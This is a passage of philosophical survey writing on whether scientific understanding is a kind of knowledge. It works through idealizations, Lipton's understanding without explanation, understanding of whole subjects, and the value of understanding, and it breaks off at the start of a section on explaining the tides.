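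Angela Potochnik concludes from idealizations that understanding does not require truth. She thinks scientists study very complex systems, and that their interests and limited minds lead them to focus on some causal patterns and misrepresent the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she and Strevens may be explaining different things. Potochnik seems to want to explain the concrete behaviour of the gas in a particular container, to which the attraction contributes, while Strevens wants to explain a more abstract fact, such as the rough doubling. If they were explaining the same thing, they might largely agree.

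Elgin disagrees with both. She thinks Potochnik makes too much of human limitations, and compares models to calculus, which nobody regards as a crutch. One of Potochnik's examples is a dripping tap. Just before a drop breaks off, physicists can treat the water as a line and leave out gravity. Elgin argues that even if someone could solve the full equations, the solution would not show that gravity was irrelevant, or that other liquids form drops in the same way.

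Elgin defends the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together, against Strevens. He considers it incomplete because it leaves out the mechanisms by which particular species multiply or die off. Elgin answers that the model applies to cheetahs and gazelles, to starfish and molluscs, and even to predatory lenders and their borrowers. She argues that a separate detailed account of each pair would hide the fact that the differences in mechanism do not matter to the pattern.

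Elgin is probably right that people would miss these patterns without false models. But it is true that gravity does not affect the shape of the drop as it breaks off, and that the pattern does not depend on the species. Kelp's all-knowing being would know both facts without a model. These examples therefore show how people come to see such facts, but they do not show that people gain something other than knowledge. Emily Sullivan and Khalifa reached a similar conclusion in 2019, arguing that the false parts of an idealization are merely convenient and that only its true parts contribute to understanding.

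### Would a more accurate account be better?

Doyle and colleagues, who include Khalifa, propose a precise test. Understanding can do without truth if some statement meets three conditions:

1. It is false.
2. Accepting it provides understanding of something.
3. Dropping it, or accepting a more accurate statement instead, would not provide better understanding.

Copernicus's circular orbits fail the third condition, because Kepler's ellipses provide better understanding. But Doyle and colleagues argue that the assumption that gas molecules do not affect one another meets all three. It makes the gas law easier to derive, makes clear that the forces between molecules do not matter, and helps physicists build new models. For example, by treating liquid helium as a gas of particles that do not affect one another, physicists can predict that it will change into an unusual state at 3.3 kelvins.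 The change actually happens at 2.17 kelvins, but they are right that the state exists.

A critic can answer that physicists could derive the law from the virial equation instead. As the volume grows, B/V and the later terms shrink towards zero, leaving the ideal gas law. This also shows why the forces can be left out. Doyle and colleagues reply that this derivation is harder and also relies on a falsehood, that the gas has infinitely many molecules in an infinite volume. They think neither derivation is better in every respect, and that a tie is enough to meet the third condition.

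But a physicist can know both derivations. She would then understand the gas law better than someone who knew only the short one, because she would know why its false assumption is harmless. Doyle and colleagues almost concede this. They say that a physicist may accept that the molecules do not interact, but should *believe* that the interactions make no difference to the law. They also allow that the falsehoods may be valuable only as a means to true beliefs.

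*Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* defends a reading of Elgin on which the falsehoods are useful instruments but do not themselves provide understanding, so she could agree. On either account, idealizations show that a person can understand something without believing every sentence of the model she uses. Reductionists can accept this, since they never had to claim that she believes the whole model, and it does not follow that she can understand something without knowledge.

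Elgin's 2022 paper follows Hills in treating grasping as an ability, which with scientific models means the ability to draw inferences. Her book *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) likewise treats people who seek knowledge and understanding as agents, not onlookers. If understanding a gas consists partly in being able to reason with a model of it, understanding may be more than knowing facts about the gas. But the difference would come from the ability, not from the model being false, since a person can also reason skilfully with a model that is entirely true.

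## Can someone understand without having an explanation?

Peter Lipton argued in "Understanding Without Explanation" (2009) that a person can understand why something is so without having an explanation of it. He used the example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system in which geared arms carry the planets round the Sun. An orrery contains no statements, but Lipton thought someone could learn from one why the planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

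### Lipton's argument

In earlier work, Lipton had identified the understanding that an explanation gives us with knowledge of causes. By 2009 he had a longer list. As Khalifa sets out the argument, Lipton distinguishes an explanation from the benefits of having one, and identifies understanding with the benefits. He names four, all of them kinds of knowledge:

- *causes*: what brought the thing about;
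- *necessity*: that it had to be so;
- *possibility*: how it could have come about, or could have been different;
- *unity*: how it fits into a pattern with other things.

Khalifa compares explanations to burning wood, which is one way to get heat but not the only one. If someone can get one of the four benefits in another way, she understands without an explanation. Lipton is concerned only with understanding why, so his argument does not depend on practical skills such as riding a bicycle, which many people can do without understanding the physics. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) quotes Lipton's conclusion that understanding is "more extensive and more varied in its sources" than his opponents allow.

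### The model of the planets

Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every 26 months it drifts westward for some weeks. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, and Mars, on its wider orbit, at about 24. When the Earth passes between Mars and the Sun, it is overtaking Mars, so Mars seems to move westward by about a third of a degree a night. When the planets are on opposite sides of the Sun, they are moving in opposite directions, and Mars seems to move eastward faster than usual. Someone who turns the handle of an orrery and looks along the line from the Earth to Mars can see this happen without knowing any of the figures.

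Lipton says the person now knows what causes the backward motion, though she may be unable to put it into words. He holds that an explanation has to be explicit, so "there is such a thing as tacit understanding, but not tacit explanation". He thinks a scientist who has learned through long practice how a complicated machine behaves also has tacit understanding.

Strevens answers that a person can grasp an explanation without being able to state it. On his view, the woman with the orrery grasps the explanation and is merely "the wrong person for the job" of communicating it. Höhl (2024), in *Scientific Understanding*, quotes a similar reply from Victor Gijsbers. Gijsbers argues that if seeing the planets go backwards were enough, we could understand the motion by looking at the night sky. The woman also has to pick out what matters, which is that the Earth takes less time than Mars to go round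 the Sun. He thinks that anyone who has grasped this has an explanation, even if she lacks the vocabulary to express it.

Höhl adds that if someone could make none of her understanding explicit, nobody, including her, could tell whether she had understood. This goes too far, because she could show us without speaking. For example, we could ask her to set the planets on the orrery so that Mars is about to turn back.

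Lipton also mentions a person who never properly understood the backward motion until she saw it in a planetarium. Höhl points out that she already knew about the motion and may have had an explanation of it. If so, she is like the pupil who knew every line of the proof but could not see why the theorem followed. The planetarium helped her grasp an explanation, which does not show that she could have understood the motion without one.

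### Galileo's falling weights

Lipton's second main example is Galileo's argument against the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster. Suppose a 10-kilogram weight falls faster than a 5-kilogram weight, and the two are tied together. The lighter weight should hold the heavier one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the 10-kilogram weight alone. But the pair is also a single 15-kilogram body, so it should fall faster. It can't do both, so falling bodies must accelerate at the same rate whatever their mass.

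Lipton thinks that anyone who follows this argument understands why acceleration must be independent of mass, because she knows that it could not be otherwise. But he denies that the argument is an explanation, since it gives no cause and only shows that the opposite view leads to a contradiction. The physical explanation, by contrast, is that the Earth pulls on the 10-kilogram weight with a force of about 98 newtons and on the 5-kilogram weight with about 49. The force on the heavier weight is twice as great, but that weight is also twice as hard to accelerate, so both speed up by 9.8 metres per second every second.

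Höhl objects that explanations need not cite causes. On her view, Galileo's argument contains a logical explanation, which is that acceleration is independent of mass because otherwise one body would fall both faster and slower than another. But a proof can show that something is true without explaining why. Khalifa gives an example about parity, a quantity in particle physics. Either parity is conserved in strong interactions or unicorns exist. Unicorns do not exist, so parity is conserved. This argument is sound but explains nothing, so Höhl needs to say how Galileo's argument differs from it.

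Strevens poses a dilemma about Galileo's argument, which relies on the intuition that adding a rope does not affect how things fall. If this intuition is part of the correct physical explanation, then a person who follows the argument grasps part of that explanation implicitly. If it is not, she only seems to understand, like a creationist who is satisfied with a false account of the Grand Canyon.

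It is also doubtful that Galileo proved a necessity. Khalifa notes that several philosophers think the argument makes the Aristotelian view implausible but doesn't show that it is impossible. If lead fell faster than wood regardless of weight, a piece of lead tied to a piece of wood could fall at an intermediate speed without contradiction. So Galileo's reasoning counts against the idea that weight alone determines how fast things fall, but people needed experiments to find out that lead and wood fall alike. Someone who knew only the argument would know that one tempting answer was wrong, but nothing about what does determine the acceleration.

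### How something could have happened

Lipton's example of knowledge of possibility is a boxing match. The better boxer has agreed to lose on purpose in the tenth round, but a lucky punch knocks him out in the fifth. According to Lipton, a spectator who knows about the agreement but not the punch has some understanding of why the better boxer lost, since she knows he would have lost anyway. Strevens denies this because she has the wrong explanation. He seems right that she doesn't understand why the man lost, although she knows something true and relevant about the result.

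Scientific models provide better examples. Verreault-Julien (2019), in *Understanding does not depend on (causal) explanation*, argues against what he calls the narrow knowledge account of understanding, which holds that understanding requires knowledge of causes and that only an explanation can provide this knowledge.

He challenges the claim about causes by citing the large literature on non-causal explanations, including the case of the Königsberg bridges. The city had seven bridges connecting four areas, and nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Each time a walker passes through an area, they use two of its bridges, one to enter and one to leave, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four areas had an odd number. This explains why every attempt failed, but it does not identify a cause of any walker's failure.

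He argues against the claim that only explanations provide the relevant knowledge by using models that describe how something *could* happen. The economist Thomas Schelling represented people from two groups as counters of two colours on a checkerboard with some empty squares. In one version, a counter moves only if fewer than half its neighbours share its colour. A counter with four neighbours of each colour stays. If one neighbour of its own colour is replaced by one of the other, it moves, which may cause some of its former neighbours to move too. Large areas of a single colour typically form, although every counter would have stayed in an evenly mixed area.

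Social scientists had believed that only strong prejudice could produce segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling's model showed that a mere preference for not being in the minority could do it too. But nobody could conclude from the model alone that any particular city had become segregated this way.

Verreault-Julien's other case is the Hawk-Dove model, from the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. Animals of the same species often settle contests without fighting to the death, and many biologists thought this restraint evolved because it benefited the group. In a simple version of the model, hawks always fight and doves always give way to hawks. Suppose winning a contest over food raises an animal's reproductive success by 10 units and an injury reduces it by 30. Two hawks who meet are equally likely to win or be injured, so each loses 10 on average. A dove who meets a hawk gets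 nothing, and two doves who meet gain 5 each on average. In a population of only hawks, a dove would do better than a hawk, so doves would spread until only a third of the animals were hawks. Restraint could therefore evolve because it benefits individuals.

Verreault-Julien points out that scientists say these models improved their understanding, and he thinks philosophers who disagree have the burden of proof. On his account, an explanation must be true, but what gives understanding need only meet three conditions:

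1. What does the explaining, or what it explains, is possible or impossible in the sense relevant to the question.
2. The first implies the second, or gives it some probability.
3. The link between them supports at least one answer to a what-if question.

An obvious objection is that false stories would give understanding too. Verreault-Julien replies that the creationists' flood story does not because, given what geologists know, a flood could not have produced the Grand Canyon in a year. The story also supports a false answer to a what-if question, since the canyon would not have formed if there had been such a flood. His first condition admits impossible statements as well as possible ones, because scientists sometimes learn from asking what it would have taken for an impossible thing to happen. But every statement is one or the other, so the condition excludes nothing until someone settles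 which question is being asked.

Whether someone understands then depends largely on the question. Suppose a woman wants to know why her own city is segregated, and knows only the checkerboard model. She doesn't understand why, because she knows one way it could have happened but not whether it did happen that way. She does understand why segregation *can* arise without strong prejudice. But the model gives a true explanation of that, since the counters separate because of the rule by which they move. A defender of the knowledge-of-explanation view can therefore say that she does know an explanation, but of how segregation can arise rather than of why her city is segregated.

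Verreault-Julien can reply that the model also gives her information about her city, for instance that reducing prejudice might not end segregation there. This is a gain, but a modest one if she has no evidence about why her neighbours moved.

### Things that have no explanation

The people in the critics' examples so far lack an explanation, but in most of the examples one exists. In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén argues that we can also understand things that have no explanation. He holds that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what depends on it. The more accurate and comprehensive her model, the better she understands the phenomenon. The map of the machine with six dials is such a model. These models also show what does *not* depend on what, as the missing arrows on that map do.

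One of Dellsén's examples is the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetic forces. No accepted theory explains its value, and physicists know it only by measurement. Suppose nothing explains it. A physicist who discovered this would understand electromagnetism better than one who was still looking for an explanation, because her model would correctly show that the value depends on nothing else. Yet she would not have an explanation of its value.

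In a related example, Kvanvig imagines an electron that goes left when it was equally likely to go right. Khalifa replies that the chance process does explain why it went left. Dellsén changes the example so that the electron is a trillion times more likely to go right but still goes left. Citing those odds makes the result look more surprising, and we don't expect a good explanation to do that.

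In another example, someone understands a thing by using it to explain something else. Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits. His proposal explained why hydrogen gives off light of only certain colours. For example, an electron that drops from the third orbit to the second loses a fixed amount of energy, which comes out as red light. Dellsén thinks Bohr improved our understanding of the atom even though he explained the light and assumed the orbits. This example is less convincing because Bohr arguably did explain a fact about the atom, namely that hydrogen atoms give off only certain colours.

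Dellsén also reinterprets Galileo's argument. He thinks it improves our understanding by showing that two things are independent, whether or not they had to be. He compares it to the discovery that the Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away. Astronomers long suspected a connection between their nearly equal apparent sizes, but neither depends on the other. A critic could say that the widths and distances explain why the two look nearly the same size, but learning that there is no further connection still seems to add to our understanding.

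Dellsén uses these examples against the view that understanding a *phenomenon* requires an explanation of it or of its features. They do not refute the view that understanding *why* requires an explanation, and he does not say they do. He disagrees with Lipton that we learn from Galileo's argument why acceleration is independent of mass. Strevens's discussion of general relativity also suggests a reply about the fine-structure constant. If relativity is a fundamental theory, nobody understands why it is true, but physicists still understand it in the sense that they can explain other things with it. This does not fully answer Dellsén's point, because a physicist who learns that a value has no explanation may be no better at explaining anything else.

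### Explanation as an ideal

Khalifa accepted in 2013 that Lipton's cases involved genuine understanding, but denied that they made explanation less important. He proposed that explanation is the *ideal* of understanding, so we should judge any other way of understanding by how closely it matches what a person gets from knowing a good and correct explanation. He also made the bolder claim that for every way of understanding why something is so without an explanation, some reasonably good explanation would provide all the same understanding and more.

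Khalifa tests this on the orrery by imagining two people. Andrew has learned from the model why the planets seem to go backwards but cannot explain it. Belle knows everything Andrew knows, and she also knows which words describe the causes and can explain them aloud while she turns the handle. Khalifa counts this extra knowledge as part of understanding, and notes that teachers are rightly sceptical of students who say they understood far more than they managed to write.

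It is not clear that Belle understands the *planets* any better. Learning the French for "orbit" doesn't teach anyone more astronomy. Khalifa has another reply for anyone who thinks words don't matter. A man who cannot speak may explain how a machine works in sign language, and it would be odd to deny that this is an explanation. If Andrew can convey the same information by moving the arms and pointing, it is hard to see why that isn't an explanation too, in which case he never lacked one. This second reply is better, and it agrees with what Strevens and Gijsbers say.

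Khalifa says that Galileo's argument gives a person *critical information*, meaning true beliefs that certain possible explanations are wrong. Someone who knows that a body's acceleration results from the forces on it, and can rule out mass as the explanation, knows both what Galileo's argument taught and the right answer. Similarly, Khalifa says that someone who knows about both the agreement to fix the boxing match and the punch understands the result better than someone who knows only about the agreement.

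Lipton's remaining example, of knowing that things belong together, comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Scientists learn from model problems, and can often see that a new problem resembles an old one without being able to say how. Khalifa asks whether they have tacitly grasped a general pattern, for example that bacteria or viruses damage cells by entering along certain pathways and disrupting them. If they have, they already have what they need to form an explanation. If they haven't, someone who knows the pattern understands better than they do.

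Kelp objects to treating knowledge of a good explanation as the ideal of understanding. He imagines a student who has memorised that a falling body's acceleration depends on the forces on it and not on its mass. She may know a good explanation and yet understand very little, so knowing one can hardly be the highest degree of understanding. Khalifa can say that she has some understanding and would have more if she knew further details and could rule out rival explanations. But then the ideal becomes knowledge of many good explanations, together with whatever the memorising student lacks, rather than knowledge of just one.

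The bolder claim, that explanation is the ideal of understanding, also looks too easy to establish. Khalifa constructs Belle by giving Andrew an ability to explain, so she understands at least as well as he does. But someone who has only memorised the explanation would also understand better after an hour with the orrery, and that wouldn't make orreries the ideal of understanding. Also, if the fine-structure constant has no explanation, there can be no superior explanation of its value. Khalifa can reply that his claim covers only understanding why, and that in this case there is no *why* to understand.

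In his later book, Khalifa concedes less to Lipton. According to Dellsén, Khalifa now says that Galileo's argument gives us only "proto-understanding", because it provides information that is useful for comparing explanations but no correct explanation to believe. Dellsén objects that most people would say the argument gives us at least a little understanding. He also notes that in Lipton's version nobody is comparing explanations. Khalifa's earlier position fits the example better, because someone who knows that mass makes no difference is closer to understanding falling bodies than someone who has never considered the question.

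### Is it still knowledge?

Lipton's cases refute a narrow version of the knowledge-of-explanation view, on which a person must be able to state the cause of what she understands. But Khalifa and Strevens don't need this version. They can say that the woman with the orrery has an explanation she can't put into words, and that Galileo's reader either grasps part of an explanation or has only ruled one out.

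If grasping what depends on what always counts as having an explanation, whether or not anyone can express it, then it is hard to imagine what understanding why without an explanation would be. This defence would protect the view from Lipton's examples, but it would reduce the view to little more than the claim that understanding why something is so requires grasping what it depends on.

Reductionists can accept either result, because all four of Lipton's benefits are kinds of knowledge. Verreault-Julien likewise calls his position the *broad* knowledge account, and says that someone who learns from a model how segregation could arise has knowledge of a possibility. Kelp uses Lipton's cases to support his own theory, since knowledge can become more complete and better connected without including an explanation.

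The orrery is a harder case for reductionists who, like Sliwa, want to explain all understanding as knowing *that* something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Lipton, suggests that people may grasp a causal structure directly by handling things, and only afterwards represent it in their minds. If so, the woman at the orrery might know how the planets' movements are related before she believes any statement about them. Grimm's view allows for this, since he thinks we primarily know the relation itself. Sliwa would have to say that the woman already knows *that* the Earth is overtaking Mars, although she has no words for it. That is not absurd, because we often say that a dog knows that its owner is at the door.

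## Is understanding a whole subject more than knowing many explanations?

Lipton and his critics disagree about what it takes to understand why a single thing is so. Kvanvig is more interested in what it takes to understand a subject, such as quantum theory or the presidency, and he argues that this is not reducible to understanding why. If he is right, the knowledge-of-explanation view covers only part of understanding, even if it is right about the cases of orreries and falling weights.

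### Kvanvig's electron

Khalifa (2011), in *Is understanding explanatory or objectual?*, sets out Kvanvig's position before arguing against it. On Kvanvig's view, the connections a person grasps need not all be explanatory, since one piece of information may also imply another or make it more or less likely. To understand why something is so, she must grasp at least one relation that explains it. To understand a subject, she must grasp its explanatory relations if it has any, but if it has none, she can still understand it by grasping the other relations.

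Kvanvig's example is the electron that was equally likely to go left or right and went left. His argument has three steps:

1. If nothing explains some fact about a system, but people still understand the system, then understanding a subject does not reduce to understanding why.
2. Nothing explains why the electron went left rather than right.
3. The electron's going left rather than right is a fact about a system that people understand.

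Khalifa rejects the first step. Someone who thinks all understanding is understanding why can say that physicists understand why the system behaves as it does in general, but that nobody understands why this electron went left. Similarly, a historian can understand the First World War with no idea why one particular soldier survived it.

Khalifa also doubts the second step. Kvanvig assumes that an uncaused event has no explanation, but scientists regularly explain chance events. On Railton's account, to explain why a uranium nucleus decayed, a physicist derives its chance of decaying from a law and adds that it did decay. Khalifa thinks a physicist can explain why the electron went left in the same way, using its quantum state.

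Kvanvig can reply that this doesn't explain why the electron went left *rather than right*, since the two were equally likely. Khalifa answers with a restaurant example. If he hears that sea bass is on special, he is equally likely to order it or his usual eggplant. If he doesn't hear, he almost never orders the sea bass. Suppose that means one time in a hundred, and that he hears about the special half the time. Then the overall chance that he orders sea bass is about 26 percent, and learning that he heard about the special raises it to 50 percent. So hearing about the special helps explain why he ordered sea bass rather than eggplant, even though he was then equally likely to order either. In the same way, a different quantum state would have changed the electron's chance of going left.

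This works less well if most other quantum states would have made the electron *more* likely to go left. Its actual state would then have lowered the chance of what happened, which seems an odd explanation. But Khalifa also replies that if the quantum state doesn't explain why the electron went left rather than right, no other information is relevant either. The physicist would then have no relation to grasp, so she would not understand this fact even in Kvanvig's broader sense.

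### Khalifa's method

Khalifa also proposes a general way to reduce understanding a subject to understanding why:

1. *Match the topics.* Leticia understands Argentine economics, and Adriana understands why Argentina had an economic crisis in 2001 and 2002. Leticia understands more, but only because her topic is larger. We should compare her with someone who understands how and why the Argentine economy works as it does.
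2. *List the relations that the person grasps.* Some explain things, and others are only logical or probabilistic.
3. *Ask whether each of the others plays an explanatory role.* A relation does so if grasping it helps her explain something correctly, or helps her see why one explanation is better than a rival.
4. *Deal with the rest.* If a relation plays no such role, it belongs to a different topic or contributes nothing to her understanding.

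The third step covers a great deal. A probabilistic relation can be the thing explained, as when the fact that smoking causes cancer explains why the two are correlated. It can also be evidence for an explanation, or an explanation may presuppose a relation. Someone who says that the ink spilled because his arm bumped the inkwell presupposes that inkwells take up space. That fact doesn't explain the spill, but the explanation would make little sense without it.

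Khalifa expects objections from two sides. One side thinks that understanding a subject takes more than understanding why. They might point out that Leticia can explain the crisis as well as Adriana can, and also understands how Argentine markets behaved in 1999. Khalifa answers that if this extra information helps to explain the crisis, Leticia just understands better why it happened, and if it doesn't, it concerns a different topic.

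Other opponents think that understanding a subject takes less, because a person can do it without explaining anything. Khalifa imagines a physicist, Paul, who knows that no deterministic explanation of the electron's path is possible. Khalifa thinks that Paul understands because he can explain from the theory why no such explanation is possible, even though he may seem to understand without an explanation. Khalifa admits that he has no decisive argument against these opponents. He relies partly on his intuition that someone who knows only that two things are correlated understands neither of them.

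### What the method captures in a war

Suppose Nora can explain why the murder of an Austrian archduke in June 1914 led to a general war within six weeks, why the Western Front moved so little for more than three years, why the United States joined the war in 1917, and why Germany asked for an armistice in 1918. Most people would say she understands the First World War fairly well. Khalifa can account for this judgement, and for why someone who has memorised only names and dates does not understand the war.

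He can also account for much of what Nora knows about the order of events. The British attacked on the Somme in July 1916 partly to relieve the French at Verdun, where the Germans had been attacking since February. Nora couldn't explain the attack this way if she thought the Somme came first. She may also know that the Arab revolt against the Ottoman Empire began the month before the Somme. This helps her picture the war as a whole, but it is harder to say what it explains.

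Khalifa's method has more trouble with relative importance. Oscar can explain hundreds of things about uniforms, such as why armies replaced cloth caps with steel helmets. He may know more explanations than Nora, yet he understands the war less well. Khalifa needs to say which explanations matter most. He might choose those that explain many other things about the war, which would favour the alliances over the helmets. But some facts seem important for other reasons. If Nora could explain every campaign but thought that 50,000 soldiers had died rather than roughly nine million, she would have missed something about the war itself and not only about its consequences.

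She also needs descriptive connections, for instance that Germany and the Ottoman Empire were allies, or that the fighting in East Africa belonged to the same war as the fighting in France. Khalifa can say that her explanations presuppose these connections. This is plausible, but almost any truth about the war could help explain something, so it is hard to find a connection that would count against him.

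### Baumberger's comparison

Baumberger argues that understanding why is neither sufficient nor always necessary for understanding a subject. It is not sufficient because a person must also see how the explanations fit together. Nora might know that German submarine attacks helped bring the United States into the First World War, and that Germany launched an offensive in the spring of 1918 because it wanted a quick victory. She might not realise that Germany was in a hurry because American troops were arriving.

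Khalifa can answer that Nora lacks a further explanation, of why Germany was in a hurry. But this reply doesn't cover every connection between explanations. Trench warfare also set in at Gallipoli, for reasons like those in France. Noticing the similarity seems to improve Nora's understanding of the war, although neither stalemate explains the other.

Baumberger borrows an example from Victor Gijsbers to show that understanding a subject doesn't always require understanding why. Eighteenth-century biologists classified animals without trying to explain their features. Their classifications revealed important similarities and helped biologists predict whether a newly discovered species would be warm-blooded or cold-blooded. Baumberger thinks these biologists understood the animal kingdom to some extent, though not why any animal had the features it did.

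Höhl replies that these biologists did have explanations. They could say that a new species of turtle was cold-blooded because it belonged to a group whose members were all cold-blooded. She grants that this may not be a very satisfying explanation. It may not be an explanation at all, since it seems to give only a reason to *expect* the turtle to be cold-blooded, and Lipton distinguished reasons for belief from explanations. Höhl can count it as one because she uses a broad notion of explanation, on which an explanation gives reasons for a thing's features. This broad notion makes the reduction easier to defend but less informative.

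She has a stronger objection to Baumberger's other claim, that understanding global warming takes more of the same abilities as understanding its causes. This claim suggests that the two differ in degree, not in kind. Grimm similarly thinks that a person who understands the United States House of Representatives grasps a web of dependence, whereas someone who understands why a cup spilled grasps a single chain.

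Baumberger's wider aim is to compare each kind of understanding with the matching kind of knowledge. His conclusions are:

| Kind of understanding | Matching knowledge | Can someone have the knowledge without the understanding? | Can someone have the understanding without the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding that something is so | Knowing that it is so | No | No |
| Understanding why | Knowing why | Yes, if she lacks the ability to explain and to answer what-if questions | Yes, through luck or idealizations |
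| Understanding a subject | Knowing the subject | Yes, if she knows how the facts are related but lacks the ability to explain them | Yes, through luck or false central beliefs |

The third row avoids unfairly comparing a whole subject with a single fact. The philosopher Berit Brogaard holds that understanding a subject is knowing the important facts about it and how they are related. Baumberger agrees that a person who knows all this knows the subject, but thinks that understanding it also requires abilities. He therefore relies on the same considerations about ability, luck and falsehood that he uses for understanding why. A reductionist who can answer those can give the same answers for whole subjects.

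Arguments from luck are even less persuasive here than for understanding why. Baumberger admits that a guesser is very unlikely to write an entirely accurate book about global warming, and that intuitions about such cases vary widely. He thinks false central beliefs, such as Copernicus's belief in circular orbits, make a clearer case that understanding is distinct from knowledge.

### Kelp's complete and well-connected knowledge

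Kelp agrees with Kvanvig that a person who understands a subject grasps a connected whole, and with the reductionists that she does so by knowing things. His account covers people, objects, events and processes, which he calls phenomena. The *full account* of a phenomenon consists of all the truths that describe it and its place among other things. For Kelp, the ideal is complete and maximally well-connected knowledge of this full account, and the closer a person comes to it, the better she understands the phenomenon. On his view, it is true in a given context to say outright that she "understands" the phenomenon if and only if she is close enough to the ideal that she would probably succeed at any task the context sets, if she had the necessary skills and used them in good conditions.

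Kelp illustrates the connections with an example. A woman has heard, each time in a different language, that a liquid turned blue litmus paper red, that only acids do this, and that the liquid is an acid. Her knowledge becomes well connected when, for instance, she believes that the liquid is an acid *because* it turned the paper red and only acids do that.

On this account, Nora understands the war better for knowing how many soldiers died and when the Arab revolt began, whether or not these facts explain anything. The relative importance of facts is still a problem. Kelp says we can't measure understanding just by counting known truths, because understanding varies in breadth and depth, but he gives only a rule for simple cases, not a general measure. One person understands something better than another if she believes everything he believes about it, knows everything he knows about it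 and more, and her beliefs rest on one another in every way that his do. The rule doesn't apply to Nora and Oscar, since each knows things that the other doesn't.

The context sets the threshold for outright understanding, as on Wilkenfeld's account. Kelp includes the condition about skills so that a dyslexic student can count as understanding a topic without being able to do the tasks that teachers normally set. It also allows his passive all-knowing being to understand everything. A critic such as Hills may object that Kelp has left out part of understanding. If a person would succeed only after we gave her the ability to draw inferences, Hills would say that she doesn't yet understand.

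### Would justified belief do?

Kelp conceded in 2015 that he could have stated his account in terms of justified belief, or justified true belief, and still avoided the problems his rivals face. He later argued that the account requires knowledge. He compares a biologist who has carefully researched a biological phenomenon with the founder of a sect, who makes up a theory of it to serve his own interests. By coincidence, the founder ends up with exactly the biologist's beliefs, all of them true. Kelp thinks the biologist understands the phenomenon better. Kvanvig seems committed to saying that they understand it equally well, since their beliefs are equally coherent and informative.

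Kelp argues against Elgin by comparing a political scientist who has studied a recent event with a brain in a vat that has had exactly the same experiences. The brain's world contains no politics, so the event never happened there. Kelp again thinks the political scientist understands better.

These examples do not show that understanding requires knowledge. The sect founder has true beliefs without good grounds, and the brain has good grounds, at least from its own point of view, but false beliefs. Neither has a justified true belief that falls short of knowledge because of luck. Only such a case would test whether understanding requires knowledge or only justified true belief, and philosophers disagree about those cases.

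Ross objects that a historian's understanding of why the Roman Empire collapsed depends on a vast number of beliefs, which she got from inference and from sources of varying reliability, and that it is implausible that she knows all of them. Kelp could reply that someone with a true belief is closer to complete knowledge than someone with no belief, so a true belief can improve her understanding without being knowledge. Ross finds this reply promising but thinks that, if it is right, how well the historian understands may no longer depend only on what she knows.

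### What role is left for explanation?

Lipton held that explanations set the standard for what counts as understanding, even though people can understand without them. Kelp rejects this standard, partly because of the student who had merely memorised an explanation. He also imagines a student who learns the best and most complete explanation of a phenomenon from a teacher. She later hears a rival explanation that seems just as plausible, then learns of an argument that rules it out. She now understands the phenomenon better than she did at first, although she knows the same explanation of it. Kelp concludes that knowing even the best explanation falls short of ideal understanding.

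He still wants to preserve some link between understanding and explanation, and hypothesizes that nobody can understand a subject beyond a certain degree without knowing explanations. This would fit the eighteenth-century biologists, who understood animals a little but not very well.

Khalifa's 2017 theory already accounts for Kelp's student, because on that theory a person understands better once she has compared an explanation with its rivals. The two philosophers' views are now fairly close, but they still disagree about truths that play no explanatory role, which Kelp counts towards understanding and Khalifa does not.

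### Is understanding worth more than knowledge?

Kvanvig also distinguishes understanding from knowledge on the basis of value. Most people assume that knowing something is better than merely being right about it, but it is hard to say why. Suppose you have a true belief about when a train leaves. If truth is all that matters, it is unclear what you gain from having reached that belief by a reliable method, since the method was valuable only as a way of getting the truth. Kvanvig thinks understanding avoids this problem because organising information into a connected whole has value beyond the truth of each piece.

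Gordon (2008), in *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its Value*, reports that Zagzebski and Riggs also credit understanding with distinctive value and deny that it is a kind of knowledge. She describes a "revisionist" use of this idea, on which people may think knowledge has a special value only because they mistakenly credit it with some features of understanding.

Pritchard argues that understanding why is valuable because it is an achievement. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, reply that some understanding why is too easy to have special value. A trainee fire officer who spots faulty wiring, which he learned about in his first days of training, understands why the house burned down but can say little else about the fire. An expert on chemical reactions that give off heat could say far more.

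Carter and Gordon conclude that the special value of understanding belongs to *rich* understanding of whole subjects. Someone with rich understanding grasps many connections within a wide subject, can answer many what-if questions about it, and can easily fit new information into it. Understanding why is especially valuable only when it draws on rich understanding, as when a cancer specialist uses what she understands about lung cancer to work out why a drug trial had the results it did. Carter and Gordon also point out that we would rather understand a subject than have a "stack" of knowledge about it.

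In his 2017 book, Khalifa says that understanding is valuable only in the way that knowledge is, but that philosophers should still study it because improvements in science are increases in understanding. De Regt and Höhl find this answer disappointing, and wonder why anyone persuaded by Khalifa would go on studying the topic. But understanding could be a kind of knowledge even if that made it less interesting to philosophers.

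A difference in value would show a difference in kind only if understanding had some value that *no* knowledge has. Comparing understanding with a stack of facts doesn't establish this, because some knowledge is more valuable than other knowledge. Knowing what causes lung cancer is worth far more than knowing how many blades of grass are on a lawn. By Khalifa's own standard of fair comparison, we should compare a specialist's rich understanding of lung cancer with extensive, well-connected knowledge of it. It is much less obvious that either is better. Anyone who thinks the understanding is better probably thinks that the specialist also has an ability, and would need to argue that this ability is not part of her knowledge.

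The argument from value raises a different problem for reductionists. If well-connected true beliefs are worth as much as well-connected knowledge, then the value of understanding comes from truth and connection, whether or not understanding is knowledge. Kelp's biologist and sect founder have the same true beliefs, and those beliefs are equally coherent, so anyone who would rather be the biologist values something besides truth and coherence. But that could be good evidence, which a person can have without knowledge.

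## What does it take to understand an explanation that someone else gives?

A lung cancer specialist often has to explain the disease to a patient who knows almost nothing about it. The patient can follow her words, grasp her claims, see how they account for his illness, and judge whether the explanation is good. He may do some of these without the others, and philosophers disagree about how many he must do to understand.

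### The Moon and the tides

Ivan asks a neighbour who used to teach physics why the water in the harbour beside his home rises and falls. She says, "The Moon's gravity causes the tides."

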